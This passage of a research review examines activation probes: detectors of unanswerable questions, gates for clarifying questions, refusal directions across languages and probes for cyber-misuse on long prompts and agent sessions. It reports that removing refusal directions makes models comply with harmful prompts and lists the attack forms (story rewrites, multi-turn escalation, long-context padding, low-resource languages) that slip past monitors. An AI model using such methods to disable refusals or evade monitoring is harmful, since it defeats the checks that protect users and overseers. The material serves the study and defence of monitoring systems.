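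Lavi and colleagues found some overlap between the reasons when they applied their passage directions to SelfAware. F1 scores were only 46–57 with the old thresholds but 71–79 with new ones. This isn't conclusive either, because the difference in style between SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions may also affect the passage score. A better test would use questions of both kinds written in the same style.

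### One threshold for every reason

Kamiński and colleagues also trained probes on all but one type of question and made the model abstain on the remaining type whenever the Platt-scaled probability exceeded 0.5. Qwen and Granite abstained on 94–99% of mathematics problems, half of which were answerable, and on none of the SQuAD questions. Yet the probes ranked questions within each dataset better than chance in seven of eight cases.

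Across all the datasets, Qwen abstained on an average of 86% of the unanswerable questions and 64% of the answerable ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowered these rates to 78% and 48%. Across the four models tested, the probe raised the share of correct responses by 15 to 21 percentage points compared with no intervention, but a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary raised it by 5 to 9 points more than the probe did.

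Probes can be more useful within a single subject. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, trained probes on some SUM problems and tested them on others as the models reasoned. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes were more than 80% accurate at telling answerable problems from unanswerable ones, although most of the models failed to abstain on over half of the unanswerable problems. Monitoring the activations and prompting the model to reconsider raised one 8-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one percentage point.

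### When the information arrives in pieces

The conversation benchmark by Kamiński and colleagues has 423 conversations with 1,661 labelled turns, and the user reveals the pieces of each task in random order. The tasks are solving school mathematics problems, writing short Python functions and writing sentences from a set of data. In 21% of the conversations, the user has given everything necessary before the last turn, so the label can't be determined from the number of turns alone. Eight of the paper's authors checked the conversations and found that some supposedly necessary pieces only confirmed what anyone would assume. The team corrected the labels with the help of a language model and dropped 81 of the original 504 conversations.

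Probes trained on single questions failed on these turns. At the layers where they normally work best, their AUROC was 0.20–0.55 in three of the four models tested. Reversing the score would turn 0.20 into 0.80, but a developer would need labelled conversations to know to reverse it. Probes on the first one or two layers reached 0.77–0.85, partly by using surface features of the text. In 74–98% of conversations, the probe classified the information as sufficient too early, usually by one or two turns.

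The model's own earlier replies, which are now in the prompt, are part of the cause. Removing them raised the best AUROC for Granite from 0.789 to 0.829. Another possible cause is that a turn such as "I made 6 trays of them" is only the beginning of a problem, whereas the training data contained whole problems with a flaw. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar failure in probes that predict whether a model should speak in a group conversation. A probe trained on three-line reconstructions did little better than chance on the full conversations.

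Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached an AUROC of 0.925–0.935, but a predictor that used only how much of the conversation had passed reached 0.934. Among turns with the same turn number, the probes averaged 0.79–0.81, and a classifier that counted the words in the user's messages reached 0.79. The activations contain information about when to ask a clarifying question, but on this benchmark a probe has no demonstrated advantage over reading the text.

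### A gate that asks

Kamiński and colleagues then used the retrained probes to decide when the model should ask a question. When the calibrated probability that something is missing is at least 0.5, an added instruction makes the model ask one question about the most important gap. A simulated user replies with one missing detail it has not yet revealed, or says there are no further details.

One conversation is about a math problem in which Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each, raising $108. When the user has mentioned only the six trays, the probability is 0.995, and the model asks how many muffins each tray holds. After the user answers, the probability is 0.793, and the model asks for the price. Once the user gives the price, the probability falls to 0.345, and the model answers $144 without knowing about the donation. When the user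 mentions the donation, the probability rises to 0.403, and the model corrects its answer to $108. No threshold handles both of the last two turns correctly, because the probability is higher for the complete conversation than for the incomplete one.

Across the whole benchmark, the gate caught 68–90% of the incomplete turns, meaning those in which something was missing. Of the turns where it fired, 74–88% were incomplete, compared with 54–58% for a gate that fired equally often at random. The table shows how often the task succeeded.

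| Conversations ending in success | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Instruction to ask when unsure | 75.9% | 81.1% | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Recap of the user's messages before the final answer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |
| Probe gate | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Gate given the true labels | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
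| Random gate | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
| Gate that asks until every piece is revealed | 82.0% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 91.5% |

The probe gate was clearly better than ordinary generation for Granite and Gemma, clearly worse for Qwen, and about the same for Ministral. The random gate did far worse in every model, so timing matters. But a recap, which needs no probe, matched or beat the probe gate in every model.

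### Why better detection would add little

A perfect detector would have raised the success rate by at most 8 percentage points over the probe, and for Qwen it would still have done worse than ordinary generation. Most premature answers came on turns when the gate failed to fire, but conversations with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as those without one (within 4 points). The model usually revised its answer, as in the muffin example.

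The benchmark makes such recoveries easy because the user eventually reveals everything, whether or not the model asks. A real user might accept the $144 and leave. The results therefore probably understate the value of asking when the user wouldn't volunteer the missing detail.

The models also used their questions poorly. In 62–77% of the gated conversations, the model asked at least one question that none of the unrevealed pieces could answer. The gate that kept the model asking to the end did better than the one that used the true labels. Kamiński and colleagues take this as a sign that continuing to ask helps, though the labels may also have marked some conversations complete too soon. Nobody could deploy the better gate, because it requires knowing how many pieces the user still holds.

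They also tried a threshold based on costs,

τ = (κ + λ − 1 + a) / (a + λ)

where a is the model's accuracy on answerable questions, κ = 0.1 is the cost of an extra exchange and λ = 0.7 is the added cost of an unnecessary question. If a is 0.9, τ is 0.44. One can derive this formula by assuming that a question is worth 1 − κ when something is missing, in other words that it turns certain failure into certain success. If it raised the chance of success by only 0.3, the net gain would be 0.2 and the threshold would be 0.7/(0.2 + 0.7), or 0.78. If it raised it by less than 0.1, no question would be worth asking. The cost-based gate didn't improve on the 0.5 threshold overall, and for Gemma success fell from 58.4% to 40.7%.

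### Questions that bring no new information

A probe can also predict whether a model will succeed without the model's question improving its answer when the user has left nothing out. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had a "student" model pause while solving a mathematics problem and ask a "teacher" a question. The teacher was usually the same model with the same information. A small neural network read the student's activations before and after it wrote the question, and predicted how often the student would reach the right answer. The network predicted this better from both sets of activations than from either alone, even though the teacher had not yet replied. Writing the question apparently reveals information about whether the solution is on track.

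The predictions were only roughly calibrated. Across the four models, ECE was between 0.10 and 0.16, and their rank correlation with correctness was between 0.21 and 0.33. The main text gives Brier scores of 0.157 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.121 for the largest, but the appendix lists 0.197 and 0.195, which would mean calibration hardly improved with size.

The student drafted several questions at a time, and the gate fired if the lowest predicted success rate was 0.6 or less. In the more selective version, a separate model that grades reasoning steps also had to rate the step poorly. That version fired on 539 solutions, of which 51% had been wrong without intervention, but asking raised their overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 19.3 points where all five of the student's original answers had been wrong, but fell by 13.8 points where all five had been right.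 The latter cases were almost five times as common. Luo and colleagues suggest that the student treats being questioned as a sign that it has made a mistake.

A model with 1.7 billion parameters did not reliably do better with a more capable, 14-billion-parameter teacher than when it taught itself. It did worse with the stronger teacher when the gate checked the solution at fixed intervals, and slightly better with the more selective gate.

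## Do the signals carry over to other languages?

A refusal direction computed from English prompts affects refusal in nearly every language researchers have tried, but a detector built on it may still fail in those languages. Probes trained on English rank harmful requests above harmless ones very well in widely used languages. In low-resource languages, which have little training text, the ranking is reliable only when the harmless requests look nothing like the harmful ones. Scores also tend to be lower in these languages, so a threshold set using another language can miss many harmful requests. Probes that detect unanswerable questions also lose accuracy in other languages, though a simple correction for each language recovers some of it.

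### Computing and testing a refusal direction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, start with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in one language. At each layer, and at each token position after the user's instruction, they subtract the mean activation of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful ones. From these candidates they keep the direction whose removal most reduces the refusal score,

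R = log P(refusal tokens) − log P(all other tokens)

where the probabilities are for the first token of the answer. Refusal tokens are typical openings of a refusal, such as "Sorry", and each language has its own list.

A researcher can then test the direction r, scaled to length 1, in a second language. One way is to read the projection r·x for prompts in that language and see whether harmful ones score higher. Another is to change the activations while the model runs:

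removal: x′ = x − (r·x)r  and  addition: x′ = x + αr

If the model answers requests after removal that it used to refuse, the direction has a causal effect on refusal in that language.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose a model refuses when the projection exceeds 2, and all prompts in some language, harmful and harmless, have projections between 0.5 and 1.5. Adding 2 to every projection would make the model refuse everything, so the direction has a causal effect on refusal. But a threshold of 2 would flag none of these prompts, and no other threshold would separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones if their projections were mixed together.

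### One direction in fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues translated 572 harmful test prompts from English into 13 languages. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of the prompts in English and 57% to 83% in Yoruba. Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance sharply in every language. Removing directions from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect, with compliance usually near or above 90%. Adding a refusal direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba, adding the English direction to Gemma reduced it only from 58% to 28%.

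The directions were also roughly parallel across languages. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score near 0 means the groups overlap. Llama's score was 0.50 in English and 0.22 to 0.32 in the four other languages measured.

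The explanation fits only some of the results. Llama's silhouette score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), although the model complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The score uses distances in the whole activation space, so it can be low even when the projection onto one direction separates the groups well.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that experiment. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated it on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 24.7% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

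These high rates create a ceiling effect. In Tajik, the model refused only 8% of harmful prompts, so even a perfect intervention could raise compliance by only eight percentage points. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the room that was left:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

A value of 1 means that removing the direction eliminated every refusal, and 0 means it had no effect. The table gives values calculated from the published compliance rates.

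| Direction computed from | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction worked in all four languages, while the Bashkir and Tajik directions did not work even in their own languages. The Tajik direction did remove 63% of refusals in Belarusian, so Ivanova slightly overstates the result in concluding that directions from languages where the model rarely refuses don't reliably change refusal anywhere. The large negative values need careful interpretation. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir by 16 points, and the score is −1.30 because that drop was divided by the 12 points by which compliance could still have risen.

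The addition test avoids the ceiling because a model that complies with nearly every request can still refuse much more. Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik, and from 24% to 1% in Belarusian. The English direction therefore has a real but weaker effect in Bashkir and Tajik.

At the layer used for the interventions, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, though the two were more similar at later layers. A direction fitted at one layer in English may therefore miss a signal that appears at a different layer in Bashkir. The silhouette score fell from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. These results come from one model and use machine translations, and Ivanova had the least confidence in the checks of the Bashkir translations.

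### Can the score still tell harmful from harmless?

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested this in 23 languages. For each of three models, they averaged over ten high-resource languages to get one harmfulness direction, then projected prompts in the other languages onto it. Most AUROCs were above 0.85. Qwen2.5-7B refused only 4.4% of harmful prompts in Amharic, although its activations still separated them from harmless prompts well above chance. They conclude that these models usually represent the harm but fail to act on it.

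Their harmful prompts came from sources such as AdvBench and their harmless ones from Alpaca, so a probe could separate the two by style alone. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested whether the conclusion holds in a harder comparison. They trained logistic probes on English prompts and applied them to nine other languages, once with AdvBench and Alpaca and once with XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. (The paper's description of which XSTest prompts count as harmful is inconsistent, but its prompt counts match XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts.) The table gives AUROCs for some of these languages.

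| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench and Alpaca | Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | Aya-Expanse-8B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The XSTest probes had learned from difficult English examples, so better training data in English was not enough for Amharic.

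Poor translation could produce the same pattern. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese matched about equally well, but Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Translation quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, but this check doesn't rule it out. Many XSTest prompts depend on English double meanings, and a literal translation of "kill a Python process" could lose the harmless meaning and still translate back perfectly.

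The number of tokens per word explains part of the pattern. Qwen's tokenizer uses about eight Telugu tokens for each word of the equivalent English text. But Hindi needs slightly more tokens than Amharic and has a much smaller drop, and nine languages are too few to separate the effect of token count from that of the amount of training data.

Balani and Panda's probes show that the English boundary fits these languages badly. This does not establish their conclusion that the representation of harm itself degrades, because a probe trained on Amharic might find a different boundary that works. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained separate probes for each of 18 languages on matched harmful and harmless prompts. AUROCs were at least 0.85 in the three better-resourced of their four language groups, which include Swahili, but fell close to chance in later layers for Yoruba and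 Zulu. Some of the loss in Swahili may therefore come from using a probe trained on English, while the activations in Yoruba and Zulu seem to contain little usable information about harm at those layers. The two experiments used different prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What happens at a fixed threshold

None of these studies reports a probe's false-positive rate in each language at an unchanged threshold. The closest evidence comes from Aziz and colleagues, who found that scores shifted downward in low-resource languages. In the earlier worked example, lowering every score by one standard deviation would reduce the FPR from 5% to 0.4% and the TPR from 91% to 64%, so a team that tracked only false positives would think the detector had improved.

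For Qwen and Llama, thresholds chosen on high-resource languages often worked poorly in other languages. Choosing the threshold with one or two harmful and one or two harmless examples from the new language often raised the F1 score. With so few examples, this usually worked better than using them to compute a new direction.

Aziz and colleagues then used a classifier with ten directions to control refusal. If the classifier flagged a prompt, they added the harmfulness direction; otherwise they removed it. The table shows averages over Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. "Local examples" means they refitted the classifier and its threshold for each language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in that language.

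| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused, original model | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% |
| Harmful prompts refused, high-resource threshold | 55.1% | 84.3% | 24.3% |
| Harmful prompts refused, local examples | 62.7% | 90.8% | 48.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused, original model | 13.5% | 10.1% | 5.9% |
| Harmless prompts refused, high-resource threshold | 16.4% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
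| Harmless prompts refused, local examples | 20.2% | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| Harmful prompts flagged, local examples | 84.5% | 90.6% | 67.9% |

With the high-resource threshold, Llama refused fewer harmful prompts than it had originally, probably because each prompt the classifier missed also lost any refusal signal it had. The last row gives the classifier's TPR, but the refusal rate on harmless prompts is not its FPR, because the model can refuse a prompt that the classifier didn't flag and answer one that it did. The averages also obscure the results for Yoruba, where the original Qwen model refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones.

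Refusal rates also depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues report that Gemma answered 57% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, while the figures from Aziz and colleagues imply 33%. Wang and colleagues translated the answers into English before an automatic judge classified them. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found that it tended to overestimate refusals compared with human labels.

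The signals remain largely untested on prompts that mix languages. Ifebi and colleagues translated only the part of each harmful prompt that distinguished it from its harmless partner, leaving the rest in English. The models answered many of these prompts, but the published probe results cover only full translations.

### Three causes of failure

A model may not understand the language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a model that responded to a harmful request in Twi by copying parts of it and inventing scripture. Ivanova counts every response that isn't a refusal as compliance, so some of the responses counted as compliant in Bashkir and Tajik may be useless text. If even a probe trained on the language can't separate the prompts, moving the threshold won't help.

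The model may also understand the request but have had too little safety training in the language to refuse it. *LSR* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. A probe for harmfulness may still work here. Qwen may be an example, since Aziz and colleagues flagged 25% of harmful prompts and added the harmfulness direction without getting a refusal.

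Finally, the scores may all shift together but keep their order, in which case a few examples in the new language can correct the threshold. This fits the Zulu jailbreaks, which one detector ranked well but almost never caught. The causes overlap, because weak safety training may also lower the scores. Separating them would require training models that differ only in how much safety data they get in each language, which none of these studies did.

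### Unanswerable questions in other languages

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied probes for abstention in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*. One of their datasets, in eight languages, pairs questions containing a false assumption, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", with corrected versions. They trained a linear probe for each language and layer and tested it on all the other languages.

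Transfer was worst in the early layers and best in the middle or somewhat later ones. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, which transferred best on average, the probe trained on English was 89% accurate in English and 79% accurate in Khmer. Probes trained on Khmer lost less accuracy when applied to other languages.

Projections of the activations showed a roughly parallel structure, with true and false statements separated in a similar way in each language. This suggested two corrections that require no further training of the model or probe. Mean shifting moves all activations in the new language by the difference between the two language averages:

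x′ = x + (μ_source − μ_target)

Linear projection instead fits a matrix W that maps the new language's activations as closely as possible onto the source-language activations for the same questions, by minimising ‖X_source − X_target W‖².

For a linear probe, mean shifting is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each language, so it can't change the AUROC within any language. Any accuracy it recovers was lost because the threshold was misplaced. In a test with English, Thai and Chinese, mean shifting raised accuracy from 53% to 76% at layer 4 but only from 86.0% to 86.5% at layer 18. The threshold at layer 18 was therefore already nearly right.

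Linear projection can also change the ranking, and it nearly closed the remaining gap. On Qwen2.5-14B, a Malay probe reached 88% on projected Khmer questions, better than Khmer's own probes. That figure is somewhat optimistic because it is the best of many combinations of layer and probe language. The projection needs a few hundred translated questions, whereas mean shifting worked about as well with unrelated questions in each language. The share of unanswerable questions should still be similar across languages, or the shift will partly cancel the difference the probe is meant to detect.

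Xiao and colleagues report only accuracy on balanced data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probabilities stay calibrated. A correct detection also doesn't guarantee a better answer. When they told Qwen2.5-7B that a question might contain a false assumption, its accuracy on such questions rose from 20% to 44% in Vietnamese but only from 8% to 12% in Khmer.

### Agreement between answers

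A model's answers offer another measure of confidence that needs no activations. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, sample two answers to each calibration question and record whether they agree. Let U be a score for the first answer, such as the average probability of its tokens, S the chance that another answer would match it, and B the observed agreement, 1 or 0. Then

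E[B | U] = E[S | U]

A single comparison gives little information about one question, but averaging comparisons over questions with similar scores estimates how often the model would repeat an answer with that score. Isotonic regression maps the score to that estimate without needing to know the correct answers. After calibration, the model needs to write only one answer to each new question.

Zollo and colleagues calibrated this method on mathematics problems in some languages and tested it on others. Its ECE for answer correctness was 0.081, compared with 0.135 for the raw token probabilities. Replacing the token probabilities in the method with a probe on the last token's activation lowered the ECE only slightly, to 0.076, but improved the Brier score somewhat more, from 0.153 to 0.139.

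Sampling 100 further answers to each test question and using the rate of agreement as the confidence gave an ECE of 0.045. This takes far more computation but requires no calibration data from another language. All eight languages in the experiment, including English, Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian, are fairly well resourced. In a language the model handles poorly, it might misinterpret a question the same way every time, and the agreement would make a wrong answer look reliable.

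## Do probes hold up on long inputs and long conversations?

A probe trained on short prompts can miss nearly every attack in very long prompts, or raise false alarms on most harmless ones. Which happens depends largely on how the probe combines the scores of individual tokens. Google DeepMind has found ways of combining them that mostly avoid both problems, even without long training examples. Attacks that build up over several turns of a conversation and harmful requests rewritten as stories are harder to catch.

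### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe can score every token in the input instead of only the last one. In an input of n tokens, token j has activation x_j and score s_j. The table shows four ways to get a single score S.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean | S = (s_1 + … + s_n) / n |
| Attention-weighted mean | S = Σ a_j s_j, where a_j = exp(q·x_j) / Σ exp(q·x_i) |
| Maximum | S = the largest s_j |
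| Maximum of rolling means | S = the largest mean of k consecutive scores |

In the second rule, training sets the vector q, so the probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) appears to have been the first to use the maximum of rolling means in a probe. Another option is to use the maximum of a moving average that weights the current token and the previous average equally.

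### Ten suspicious tokens in 10,000

Suppose harmless tokens have independent scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attack contains ten consecutive tokens with a mean score of 5. A designer sets the threshold to flag 5% of harmless 100-token prompts, then applies it to 10,000-token prompts.

When the probe averages its scores over tokens, the threshold is 0.16. The ten tokens raise the average by 0.5 in a short prompt but by only 0.005 in a long one, so the probe almost never flags a long prompt, harmful or harmless. Resetting the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on long prompts would help little, since the probe would catch only about 13% of attacks.

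Attention helps only if it gives the suspicious tokens much more weight than the others. If each suspicious token gets 20 times the weight of an ordinary one, the ten together get 69% of the total weight in the short prompt and 2% in the long one. To get half the weight in the long prompt, each would need about 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Training on short prompts does little to push the probe toward such a large difference.

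The maximum still finds the attack, but every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless token exceeds the threshold with probability p, then

P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A threshold of 3.28 flags 5% of harmless short prompts but 99.4% of harmless long ones. Raising it to 4.41 brings the false positive rate on long prompts back to 5% and still catches nearly all of the attacks.

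A rolling mean is better at detecting weaker signals. If the suspicious tokens averaged 2 instead of 5, the maximum token score would catch only about 12% of long attacks at a 5% FPR. The maximum of rolling means over ten tokens would catch about 97%, because averaging reduces the random variation between tokens. The rolling mean also needs a higher threshold for longer prompts. In real prompts, neighbouring tokens have correlated scores, so false alarms should rise more slowly with length than in this example.

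### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data contained ordinary harmless prompts, harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, and actual attacks. It also included synthetic multi-turn conversations, some harmless and some in which the user's requests gradually became malicious.

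Long prompts and jailbreaks appeared only in the test data. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000. The researchers made long attacks by putting a harmful request before or after a collection of code repositories, or just before the last repository.

The threshold was chosen on a separate validation set that contained only short attacks and short harmless prompts. None of those harmless prompts were about coding, whereas all the short harmless prompts in the test were. The threshold minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on attack-like cybersecurity questions. The test included these cybersecurity questions, but the validation set did not.

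The table compares five probes trained without long prompts, one trained with them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the prompt. All but the first two probes pass each activation through a small neural network and have several attention heads, each with its own weights. MultiMax adds up the highest token score from each head. The rolling probe takes attention-weighted means over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest mean.

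| | Mean | Moving average | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling attention | Attention, long training | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless short coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short cybersecurity questions flagged | 11.4% | 16.8% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% | 14.1% |
| Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 4.9% | 19.7% |
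| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 29.3% | 13.5% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
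| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 14.2% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 35.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted test error | 6.18% | 8.63% | 3.53% | 5.35% | 2.64% | 2.38% | 2.04% |

The results on long prompts follow the pattern of the small example. The mean and the attention-weighted mean missed most attacks, while MultiMax caught nearly all of them but raised many more false alarms than on short prompts. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads, which adds up more maxima, flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The paper's text says attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs, but in its results the attention probe raised no false alarms and missed the attacks. Since each probe has only one threshold, we can't tell how much a separate threshold for long prompts would have helped.

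Rolling attention kept both error rates low, at 3.0% and 1.2%. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because their activations don't all fit in the processors' memory.

The multi-turn false-alarm rates are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test had only 61 harmless conversations. If so, a single error changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points. Even with that imprecision, the moving average's 75% is clearly too high.

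### Overall error and the choice of seed

Kramár and colleagues tested a version of the rolling probe that takes each head's maximum at test time. They write that it outperforms all the language models, but its weighted error of 2.50% was lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's and higher than Flash's (2.04%) and Pro's (2.21%).

The published totals also match a weight of 2 for missed attacks instead of the stated 5. With a weight of 5, Flash would still come first, at about 3.1%, but this probe would beat Pro, at 3.6% against 4.1%. The comparison between probes and language models therefore depends partly on the weight given to missed attacks.

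A neural probe's performance depends on the random weights it starts from, so the researchers trained each type of probe from 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across probe types, though the median improvement was 0.3. The type of probe mattered more, since with median seeds the best type had an error of 2.5% and the mean linear probe 6.4%.

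Some other seeds did much better on the test than the chosen one. Choosing a seed has the same problem as choosing a threshold, because short validation prompts don't reliably show which probe will work on long prompts and jailbreaks.

The researchers automated part of the search for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies the best programs found so far. It started from an ordinary attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers selected two, both of which used something like MultiMax. The later one performed about as well as rolling attention, and in resampled comparisons each did better about half the time.

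None of these designs solved the problems caused by the other shifts. The rolling probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories and 26% of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included conversations of this kind. Flash missed fewer of both but flagged a fifth of the harmless conversations. The study covers only what users send, so it doesn't show whether a probe could stop a harmful answer partway through.

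### When the combining rule matters less

A simple rule may be enough on texts more like the training data. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes did very well on public datasets where training and test prompts came from the same distribution. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared seven trained rules for detecting hallucinations in long answers with a detector based on the maximum. On two Llama models, all seven scored within 3.2 AUROC points of that detector, and only a smoothed version of the maximum beat it on both, by 0.1 and 1.3 points.

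Probes trained on synthetic data can also work well on real data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* used synthetic data to train probes on Llama-3.3-70B activations to recognise conversations that might lead to serious harm, and the probes performed well on six real datasets.

This probe may have worked where many probes for harmful requests failed because of what it detects. The subject of a conversation is good evidence of high stakes, as when someone describes a medical emergency, so a probe that mostly recognises subjects can do well. A cyber-misuse probe has to distinguish an attacker from a defender who is asking about the same software. The real conversations also need not be anywhere near a hundred times longer than the synthetic ones. Even if the probe ranks conversations well on all six datasets, one threshold may not suit them all.

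### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade first scores each prompt with a probe that needs little compute. It lets the prompt through if the score is at or below a threshold τ₁ and flags it if the score is at or above a higher threshold τ₂. If the score is between the two, a language model decides.

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade, which had the lowest weighted error when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. That error was lower than for either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt also had a lower error than Flash. However, they chose the best operating points using the test results, and most of the error bars overlap.

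A cascade can beat both of its parts because they make different mistakes. The rolling probe flagged about half as many harmless short cybersecurity questions as Flash, while Flash caught many more of the attacks rewritten as stories. For the same reason, sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the cascade worse, as Flash's wrong answers began to replace the probe's correct ones. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave worse results than Flash at every cost. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that probes work well as a first stage.

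A shift in the probe's scores changes how many prompts the language model receives. In the earlier worked example, harmless scores have mean 0, harmful scores have mean 3, and both have standard deviation 1. Suppose τ₁ is 1.5 and τ₂ is 3.

| | All scores down by 0.5 | Original scores | All scores up by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts sent to the language model | 2.3% | 6.5% | 15.2% |
| Harmless prompts flagged by the probe alone | 0.02% | 0.13% | 0.6% |
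| Harmful prompts let through by the probe alone | 15.9% | 6.7% | 2.3% |

An upward shift more than doubles the language model's workload. A downward shift reduces the workload but lets through more than twice as many attacks, which the language model can't catch because it never receives those prompts.

The upward shift can add an especially large amount of compute when prompts are long. If the probe uses a maximum, long prompts tend to score higher, so more of them go to the language model, which needs more compute to read them than to read short ones.

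### Monitoring an agent's session

An agent's session can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of messages, reasoning and tool output, and a monitor has to judge it while it is still going on. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI built a probe for this purpose that reads the activations of the company's model Beam. At each token, the probe updates a memory of 128 numbers, so every score can reflect earlier messages as well as the current token.

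The researchers trained the probe on about a million labelled passages, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. They set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions and kept the same thresholds for new data.

| Harmless sessions | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Main test set | 5.4% |
| Synthetic sessions in the test set | 2.5% |
| Deployment data in the test set | 6.9% |
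| Data from the vendor Handshake in the test set | 9.6% |
| Data from the vendor Gray Swan in the test set | 19.3% |
| SWE-chat, a separate collection of real coding sessions | 0.6% |

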